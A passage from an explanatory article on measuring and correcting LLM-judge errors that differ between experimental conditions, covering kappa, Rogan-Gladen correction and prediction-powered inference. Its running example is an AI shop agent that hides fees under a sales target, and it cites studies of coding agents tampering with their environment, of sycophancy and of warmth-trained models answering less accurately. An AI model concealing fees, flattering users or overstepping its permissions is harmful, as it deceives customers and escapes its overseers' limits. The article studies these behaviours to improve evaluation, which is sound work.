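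In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human labels was 0.85 for violations involving reading files, but −0.01 for tampering with the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. Because raw agreement was high, the paper attributes the negative values to how rare those violations were.

That explanation is right about the arithmetic, but with so few disagreements, kappa falls below zero only if the judge and the humans flagged almost none of the same runs. The sample therefore gives no evidence that the judge can catch those violations.

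*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason. Its validation sets contain mostly one label, so it reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These suit a lopsided sample better, but they don't show the direction of the errors. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus one, so it would be 0.80 in both columns of the 20-point example. Readers can calculate any of these statistics, and the signed error, from the four counts for each condition.

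### What Crayton's labels established

Crayton publishes those counts for the balanced sample, where a positive label means an unsupported claim:

| Condition | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | False-positive rate | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 27 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 33.3% | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 2.6% | −4.2 |
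| Neutral | 23 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 4.0% | +2.1 |
| Existence | 15 | 3 | 1 | 29 | 9.4% | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 20 | 5 | 0 | 23 | 17.9% | +10.4 |
| Authority | 28 | 1 | 0 | 19 | 5.0% | +2.1 |

A test across all six conditions could not rule out equal false-positive rates. The widest gap, between "Spontaneous" and "Soft cue", gave p = 0.157 after Crayton corrected for picking the largest of 15 possible comparisons. The correction is needed because the widest of 15 gaps will often look large by chance.

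A separate set of labels on matched cases provides more convincing evidence. Crayton took 300 model-question pairs, 50 from each of the six models, and collected the responses to four follow-up prompts for each pair. According to the judge scores, the prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt. The reference labels on the same responses showed a rise of only 2.3 points. The interval for the 7.0-point difference between the two estimates excluded zero.

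Nobody could have predicted this from the balanced sample, because labels from some conditions are a poor guide to a comparison between others. The two conditions with the most extreme false-positive rates weren't part of the 9.3-point contrast, and the balanced sample didn't include one of the two prompts in that contrast.

The evidence that the scorer overstated the effect is stronger than the evidence for the effect itself. Changing seven of the 600 reference labels behind the 2.3-point estimate would reduce it to zero. The two reference raters disagreed on 57 of the 1,200 responses (4.75%), so seven of the 600 labels could easily be doubtful. Confidence might have a small effect on the models or none.

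Both raters in Crayton were models, not people. They had a written rubric and didn't see the hypotheses or the scorer's labels. They agreed on 97.9% of the 96 responses from the balanced sample that both labelled, but only Mistral Large 3 labelled the "Spontaneous" and "Soft cue" responses. Crayton shows only that one automatic scorer and two other models disagree more under certain prompts. Human labels would be needed to show which is right.

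Crayton also checked a scorer meant to detect whether a model accepts a user's claim over several turns. It was based on an existing test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to the reference rater, models accepted the claim in 183 turns under the neutral prompt, and the scorer caught 65 of them, or 36%. Under another prompt, it caught 170 of 246, or 69%. Because the scorer missed more cases under the neutral prompt, it made the other prompt look more harmful than it is. The scorer was Crayton's own version, so the result doesn't count against the published test.

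### How many conversations people must label

Crayton estimates that detecting a gap as wide as 2.6% against 33.3% takes about 20 negative cases per condition. Detecting a 10-point gap between rates of around 20% and 30% takes about 292. The first estimate treats the responses as independent and assumes a single comparison chosen in advance, which may explain why the balanced sample didn't establish that gap even with 38 and 21 negatives in the two conditions.

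These figures count only negatives, the conversations in which the agent was honest. If the agent conceals a fee in 20% of the shop's conversations, getting 292 honest ones takes about 365 conversations from each condition, which is nearly all the conversations in the experiment. Lower error rates are easier to tell apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 15%, the shop needs about 140 honest conversations per condition, which takes about 175 conversations per condition.

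With 100 conversations per condition, the experimenter would miss that 10-point gap almost half the time, so finding no significant difference in error rates is weak evidence that the judge treats the conditions alike. Reporting the interval for the difference in signed error is more informative, because readers can compare it with the size of the claimed effect.

Misses are harder to study than false alarms because concealed fees are scarcer. A judge that misses 2 of 20 concealed fees could have a true miss rate from about 3% to 30%. Distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one would take about 200 concealed fees per condition, or 1,000 conversations. But misses distort the contrast less than false alarms do when concealment is uncommon.

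A large total number of labels doesn't make up for having few in each condition. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a person checked 200 responses spread over many categories of harmful request, but most categories contained too few for a reliable estimate of the judge's performance. An experimenter who split 200 labels evenly across ten prompts would have 20 per prompt. It would be better to concentrate the labels on the one or two contrasts that the experimenter's paper will emphasise.

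### When people disagree with one another

So far, the readers' labels have served as the right answers. If the readers err, the table measures how often the judge agrees with them, not how often it is correct, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains.

Readers' mistakes can differ between conditions too. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and the agent conceals 20 fees in each set of 100 conversations. The readers label the neutral conversations correctly, but they overlook 8 disclosures in the long sales messages and mark those fees as concealed. The table would show the judge missing 8 concealed fees, all under the sales target. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the sales target raises concealment by 8 points and that the judge misses the increase.

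*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes how to remove the readers' errors from such estimates. The method requires known human error rates and assumes that the human and the judge err independently given the true answer. That assumption is doubtful here, because both may miss a disclosure buried in a long message. Shared mistakes don't appear in the table, and they make the judge look better than it is.

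A second human's labels help to show how serious a judge's disagreement with the first human is. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon a position when a user attacks the basis of their knowledge, values or identity with philosophical arguments. GPT-4o judged whether each model had held its position or at least partly given way. On 152 responses, it agreed with a human 77.6% of the time (kappa 0.514). Two humans who labelled the same 30 responses agreed only 70.0% of the time (kappa 0.395).

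Au and Noronha conclude that the main problem is ambiguity near the boundary between holding and partly giving way, not a systematic failure of the judge. They may be right, since most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But with only 30 responses, the human kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Ambiguity also doesn't rule out judge error that differs between conditions. If one kind of argument produces more half-concessions, and the judge labels these as giving way more often than human raters do, the judge's labels will exaggerate that argument's effect.

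A judge and humans can also have similar kappas but have trouble with different cases. Alnasser and colleagues labelled what happened to a model's original claim as maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced. Kappa was 0.54 between the two humans and 0.52 between the judge and the first human, which suggests that the task was about equally hard for all of them. Yet on the responses where both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into "kept" and "dropped" raised this to 85.2%.

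The finer labels are therefore shaky, while the coarser ones look usable. Alnasser and colleagues compare models and types of challenge, but they report agreement only for each kind of label. Their 320 human labels come to about 23 per model, too few to estimate a model's error rates precisely.

Some disagreements arise because two labels are both reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing people to pick one label hides this. Two raters may both find "yes" and "no" defensible, but one picks "yes" and the other picks "no". If people and the judge choose differently in such cases, the judge seems wrong even though it interpreted the text as they did.

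Allowing for several acceptable labels can change which judge looks best. When Guerdan and colleagues did this on a task of labelling toxic comments, Mistral Small rose from seventh of eight judges to first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the usual forced-choice comparison had favoured, was 30% less consistent with human decisions. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate which other labels those people would have accepted. The size of the effect depends on the assumptions in that simulation.

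In the shop example, the sales target may produce more borderline wording. If the agent often writes "our usual exchange terms cover the small print", readers may tend to count this as a hint of a fee, while the judge tends not to. The table would then show extra false positives under the sales target, even though neither the readers nor the judge had misread the text.

Guerdan and colleagues first recommend writing instructions that settle such cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" label. Where that isn't possible, they recommend letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable. If items already have single labels, it helps to also collect all the reasonable labels for a small subset. Their experiments used 100 items rated both ways.

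The shop's experimenter could then report the "maybe" labels by condition. Suppose readers find 18 clear cases of concealment in each condition, plus 3 borderline cases in the neutral condition and 12 under the sales target. The difference between conditions is zero if borderline cases don't count as concealment and 9 points if they do. The experimenter can't decide between these answers by collecting more labels, because the right one depends on what they mean by concealment.

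### Warm models and a pooled check

Pooled agreement is least reassuring when a condition changes a model's tone. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals on questions with known answers. GPT-4o graded the replies using a prompt that included a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. *Nature* later published the study under a new title, as the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports.

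To check the judge, two of the researchers graded 235 replies by the same criteria. They agreed 95.7% of the time. The judge agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.73. They chose the sample to cover different levels of warmth, but the 2025 preprint gives agreement only for the whole sample. It doesn't mention whether the graders knew which kind of model had written each reply, and a warm reply would often be easy to recognise.

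The judge's 90.2% agreement with the first grader doesn't rule out a large error in the contrast between warm and original models. They disagreed on about 23 of the 235 replies. Suppose half of the 235 came from warm models, and the judge wrongly failed 16 warm replies and 7 original ones. The judge would then have overstated the contrast by nearly 8 points, which is more than the whole average effect. If it had instead wrongly failed 7 warm replies and 16 original ones, the real effect would be about twice as large as the published one. The sample also balanced correct and incorrect replies, so its proportions don't carry over exactly to the full study.

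The judge could err in either direction. Its instructions were to accept a reply if any part matched the correct answer. A warm reply that sympathises with a false belief before giving the right answer would pass, which could hide some of the harm. But the judge might also overlook a correct answer surrounded by reassurance.

Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained two models to sound colder. These did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining as such didn't cause the warm models' lower scores. Judge error is still possible, because blunt replies may be easier to grade. GPT-4o also judged whether the models complied with harmful requests, and it found similar refusal rates for warm and original models. That counts against a general bias in judging warm text, although spotting a refusal is easier than grading an answer.

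Grading errors can't easily explain the largest effects. When users sounded sad and stated a false belief, the accuracy of one model, Qwen-32B, fell from 76.8% to 49.3% after warmth training. Grading errors could account for that drop of over 27 points only if they were far more common in this setting than in the checked sample, and nearly all in one direction. Warmth training therefore very probably makes some models less accurate in some conversations, though the 7.4-point average effect is less certain.

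The researchers could split their 235 labels by type of model without grading more replies. But with about 117 replies from each type of model, the difference in signed error would have a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, as large as the effect in question. Narrowing that margin to 3 points would take more than 800 graded replies from each type.

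## What can be done when the judge's errors differ between conditions?

The shop's judge scores show a 12-point rise in concealed fees under the sales target, but the readers find no rise. The experimenter can repair the checklist, correct the judge's rates with arithmetic, have people label every conversation in the comparison, or withdraw the claim. The options that take less work depend on stronger assumptions about the judge, and a correction based on a wrong assumption can make the result less accurate.

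### Repairing the checklist

The experimenter can start by reading the 16 false alarms in the sales-target sample. Suppose ten of them come from the judge misreading "just $15 more" in the fourth check. The experimenter can add to the check that a price difference is not a total. If this removes those ten errors and changes nothing else, the false-positive rate under the sales target falls from 20% to 7.5%. The judge then overstates the contrast by 2 points instead of 12.

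The judge has to re-score both conditions with the new checklist, which takes only computing time. The new wording will naturally do well on the conversations that prompted it, so readers need to test it by labelling a fresh sample from each condition. At five minutes each, labelling 200 conversations takes about 17 hours. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* points out that tools for building judges rarely keep the data for adjusting a judge separate from the data for testing it.

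The experimenter should assess the repair by its error rates in each condition, before looking at the new contrast.

Adding more judges is a less reliable fix. On τ-bench, the four judges that Li tested erred in different directions. The error in the retail contrast was 0.5 points when at least three judges had to accept a conversation for it to count as a success, but 8.3 points when two were enough. On the coding tasks, all the judges erred in favour of the more capable agents, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for individual judges.

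### Correcting the rates with arithmetic

If the experimenter knows how often the judge errs, the formula for the scored rate can be run backwards. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978:

corrected rate = (scored rate − FP) / J

The subtraction removes the false alarms that the judge would raise if nobody concealed anything. Dividing by Youden's J (1 − FP − FN) then undoes the shrinkage.

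Correcting each condition with its own error rates removes the false effect on outcome B. The judge misses 10% of concealed fees in both conditions. In the neutral condition, its false-positive rate is 5%, so J is 0.85 and the corrected rate is (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 20%. Under the sales target, its false-positive rate is 20%, so J is 0.70 and the corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.20) / 0.70, also 20%.

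It comes back if the experimenter uses the same error rates for both conditions. In the pooled sample, the judge raised 20 false alarms on 160 honest conversations, a false-positive rate of 12.5%. That is too high for the neutral condition and too low for the other:

| Error rates used in the correction | Neutral | Sales target | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 34% | 12 points |
| Measured in each condition | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
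| Pooled over both conditions | 12.3% | 27.7% | 15.5 points |
| Neutral rates used for both | 20% | 34.1% | 14.1 points |

If both conditions have the same error rates, the false-positive rate cancels in the subtraction, and the corrected contrast is the scored contrast divided by J. Here that is 12 / 0.775, or 15.5 points. J is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, so this correction always makes the contrast larger and never changes its sign. It reverses the shrinkage caused by equal error rates, but if the error rates differ, it also enlarges any effect that difference has created.

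### Borrowed error rates

An experimenter could save labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct every later condition. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the assumption that would justify this, which is that the judge's verdict depends on the true label in the same way in the labelled sample and in the outputs to be corrected. If that holds, the correction works on average even when the two sets have quite different shares of correct answers.

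Sales talk breaks this assumption, because it changes how the judge reads an honest conversation. Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for errors that depend on something measurable, such as length. The error rates are estimated separately for short and long responses, each group is corrected, and the results are averaged. This would help the shop only if the judge erred equally often on pushy and plain messages of the same length.

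Fiedler shows that correcting a judge's scores with borrowed error rates can make a comparison much less accurate. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased this deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval for the difference from −49.3 to −19.4. Dividing 12.7 by the J for Qwen's answers, about 0.38, gives roughly the same figure. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the judge could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

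Testing whether J differs between the models would have revealed the problem in biology, but not in mathematics. In mathematics, Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to detect a difference in the judge's quality therefore doesn't justify sharing error rates, especially when the conditions are close in accuracy.

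Developers who test successive versions of an agent have the most to gain from borrowing error rates, because they would otherwise need new labels for every release. Li tried this on the 60 comparisons of coding agents, correcting each new version's score with error rates measured on the old version. The correction raised the average error in the contrast from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of the comparisons, it produced a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which had to be reset to 0% or 100%.

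Li derives the reason. If the old version's error rates are known exactly, the correction removes the shrinkage but leaves an error of

differential part / J of the old version

For the shop, that is 12 / 0.85, or the 14.1 points in the table. The coding judges' J was much lower, typically between 0.19 and 0.38, so dividing by it made their differential error about three to five times as large. It also enlarged the random error in the estimated rates, but that explains only part of the increase. Borrowed rates made the error 5.2 times as large for the real judges, compared with 1.7 times for simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent. For Claude Opus 5.5, which judged only part of the sample, the average error rose much less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

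*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a way to check a borrowed adjustment before relying on it. The experimenter adjusts a judge's scores using labels from one system, then labels a small sample from each new system to see whether the adjusted scores are right on average. If they aren't, the experimenter recalibrates or makes no claim about that system's score. In the paper's test, the adjustment worked for three other systems but failed for one designed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the test shows agreement with a stronger model, not with people. A small sample may also miss a moderate error. The shop would need labels from the sales-target condition for this check anyway, and could use them to correct that condition directly.

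### How uncertain a corrected rate is

Measuring the error rates in each condition removes the bias, but each rate then rests on few labels. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend allows for this. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of a corrected rate p is

variance = [s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² × FP(1 − FP)/h + p² × FN(1 − FN)/c] / J²

where s is the scored rate, n the number of conversations judged, h the number of honest conversations in the labelled sample, and c the number with a concealed fee. Running the judge on more conversations reduces only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more, and dividing by J² inflates all three.

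In simulations with a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the judge's raw labels almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected intervals also worked well on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. The labelled and unlabelled votes came from random splits of the same data, so this did not test whether error rates measured in one condition can be used in another.

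In Crayton's experiment, this uncertainty left the contrast between conditions inconclusive. The automatic scorer measured an 11.3-point rise in unsupported claims under the prompt that insisted an invented thing existed. Crayton corrected each condition using error rates from 48 labelled responses from that condition, and the rise shrank to 3.2 points. The interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, which is compatible with a large increase, a large decrease or no effect. The rise was 7.0 points by Mistral's labels, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8, so the correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but too far.

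With very few labels, the correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's false-positive rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. This happens whenever the scored rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. If the shop's judge flagged 3% of conversations and its estimated false-positive rate was 5%, the formula would give a concealment rate of about −2%.

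The correction also can't recover missed defects when the judge reports none. A scored rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in one set of conversations with transaction agents, while human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead of the judge's. Readers label a random sample from each condition, and the judge scores everything. The judge's only job is to show whether the sample happened to contain more or less of the outcome than the rest:

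estimated rate = readers' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all conversations − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 34% of all 400 sales-target conversations but 38% of the 100 that people read. The sample probably contains a little more concealment than the full set, so the method lowers the readers' rate by up to 4 points. The weight λ sets how much the judge's results affect the estimate, from no adjustment at 0 to the full 4 points at 1.

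The bracket makes this method safer. If the sample is random, the judge's rate in the sample equals its rate in the whole on average, however biased the judge is, so its bias cancels within each condition. The false-positive rate can be 5% in one condition and 20% in the other without distorting the contrast. The method also avoids dividing by J. A version called PPI++ uses a formula to set λ so that the estimate is as precise as possible. λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is roughly the readers' own result.

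For the shop, the tuned λ is about 0.8 in the neutral condition and 0.5 under the sales target. These are the margins of error when readers label 100 of the 400 conversations in each condition, treating the conversations as unpaired:

| Method | Estimated contrast | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 12 points | ±6.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen, rates from each condition | 0 points | ±11.8 |
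| Readers' labels alone | 0 points | ±11.1 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0 points | ±9.7 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | 0 points | ±8.7 |
| Readers label all 800 conversations | 0 points | ±5.5 |

The uncorrected judge gives the only wrong answer, even though its margin of error is among the smallest. The Rogan-Gladen correction gets the right answer but is slightly less precise than discarding the judge's labels. It improves precision in the neutral condition, but under the sales target the judge's low J adds more uncertainty than the extra conversations remove.

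Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the conversations under study. If readers chose difficult conversations to label instead, the bracket would no longer average zero, and a Rogan-Gladen correction might do better as long as the judge's error rates were the same in both sets. Tuning λ on a small sample also makes the intervals slightly too narrow. In Li's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true contrast 89.5% of the time with 20 labelled tasks and 94.4% with 160.

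In Fiedler's biology comparison, this was the only kind of correction that clearly got the direction right, but it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead instead of 4.8, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. Correcting each model with its own error rates by the Rogan-Gladen formula gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to be useful. The judge's verdicts carried so little information about Gemma's answers that the prediction-powered estimate depended mostly on the labelled questions, which may by chance have suited Gemma. In such a case, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever estimate looks best.

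*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces free software that applies this method to common statistical tests. Its rule of thumb is that a judge is worth including if the squared correlation between its labels and the readers' is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The software gives no result if there are fewer than 15 human labels. For the shop's judge, the squared correlation is 0.67 in the neutral condition but only 0.35 under the sales target, where the experimenter most needs help.

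### Labelling the whole comparison, and when to drop the judge

The most reliable fix is to have people label both conversations in every matched pair. This removes the need for any assumption about the judge, although the readers can still make mistakes. The shop's readers have already labelled 200 conversations. Labelling the other 600 would take about 50 more hours and cut the margin of error from 11.1 points to 5.5.

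Reading a random sample of pairs takes less work, and the judge can then add some precision, depending on the same squared correlation. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs with a judge if it would have used 100 without one. At a squared correlation of 0.8, the study needs 33 human labels if the judge scores 200 outputs and 25 if it scores 400. At 0.1, it needs 95 and 92. However many outputs the judge scores, the number can't fall below 100 × (1 − squared correlation), which is 20 at 0.8 and 90 at 0.1.

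For the shop, readers working alone would need about 162 conversations per condition to match the tuned estimate from 100. The judge therefore saves them about 124 conversations across the two conditions, or ten hours of reading. If writing, testing and repairing the checklist takes longer than that, reading would have been a better use of the experimenter's time. The judge is more useful when the same checklist serves many experiments, but each new condition still needs its own labels.

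A judge helps even less when the agents being compared are similar. With 80 labelled tasks, Li got an interval 14.9 points wide from the test results alone and 14.2 points wide with the judge's help, which is about 5% narrower. With λ fixed at 1, using the judge widened the interval to 19.8 points. Two versions of an agent mostly solve and fail the same tasks, so only the tasks where they differ show which is better, and the judges were poor at spotting those differences. The correlation between judged and real differences was typically 0.21, or 0.045 when squared. On the expert-labelled web tasks of AgentRewardBench, using the judge narrowed the interval by 13%.

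Li also calculates how many tasks a developer must label to detect a 5-point difference between two versions whose results differ on a quarter of tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting it in a pool of 300 tasks, the developer needs 217 labelled pairs without a judge and 202 with a judge as good as those on AgentRewardBench. If the conclusion must also cover future tasks, the numbers rise to 778 and 613. Many experiments are too small to detect the effect in question, even if the judge's errors are corrected.

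Lee and colleagues compare using human labels to correct a judge with the Rogan-Gladen method against using the same labels without a judge. If the judge is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, their formula implies that the corrected judge can do better only if it is correct more than about 85% of the time on each, and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Those judges had to predict which answer a particular user preferred, and people often disagree about that. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, even the older GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement. Tuned prediction-powered inference requires less accuracy from the judge, because it can give a poor judge almost no weight.

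People should do all the scoring when the experiment is small enough to read in full, when the judge's labels barely correlate with human labels, or when the effect is smaller than the remaining uncertainty about the judge's errors. The judge can still help them find conversations worth reading.

### Deciding what to do with the claim

Crayton proposes four questions about each contrast to help the experimenter decide what to publish after checking the judge. Do the two conditions measure the same thing? Did anyone measure the judge's errors in each condition? Do the labelled cases used to measure those errors represent the cases the claim covers? Does the contrast hold when the same cases get reference labels? The experimenter sets the tolerance for the last question before seeing the results.

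The answers lead to one of four decisions. Suppose the shop's experimenter allows the judge's contrast to differ from the readers' by at most 5 points, and accepts as a weaker result that the readers also find a clear rise. The judge reports a 12-point rise, and readers then label all 400 pairs:

| Decision | When it applies | Example for outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | The contrast passes all four questions | Readers find a rise of 11 points, and the interval for the gap between the two contrasts stays within 5 points |
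| Qualify | It misses the tolerance but keeps its direction | Readers find a rise of 7 points (interval 1 to 13), so the experimenter claims an increase but not its size |
| Reject | Reliable labels on the same cases contradict it | Readers find no rise (interval −6 to +6) |
| Quarantine | The labels or the conditions can't answer the question | Readers can't agree whether "our usual exchange terms" discloses a fee |

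The shop's sample of 100 conversations per condition is enough to support "reject", but not to support a claim that the sales target has no effect. The experimenter can report both facts or pay for the other 600 labels.

Crayton allows a corrected estimate only after the first three questions have satisfactory answers. Correction deals with wrong labels, but even correct labels don't help if they mean different things in different conditions. One of Crayton's prompts told the model to assume that the invented thing existed, so making up details about it was a way of following instructions, whereas under the other prompts it was an unsupported claim. On 100 matched pairs, the "Authority" prompt produced 15.0 points more unsupported claims than this one, with an interval from 6.3 to 24.3. The labels came from the reference rater, so the scorer's errors didn't affect the result. Crayton still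 quarantined it because the comparison wasn't between pressure and a neutral request.

The same could happen in the shop if the sales-target instructions also mention that the checkout page lists every fee and the neutral ones don't. An agent that leaves out the fee may then be relying on the page rather than hiding the fee. Even if readers labelled all 800 conversations perfectly, the contrast would still mix the effect of the sales target with the effect of the sentence about the checkout page. The experimenter would have to remove that sentence, or add it to both sets of instructions, and run the conversations again.
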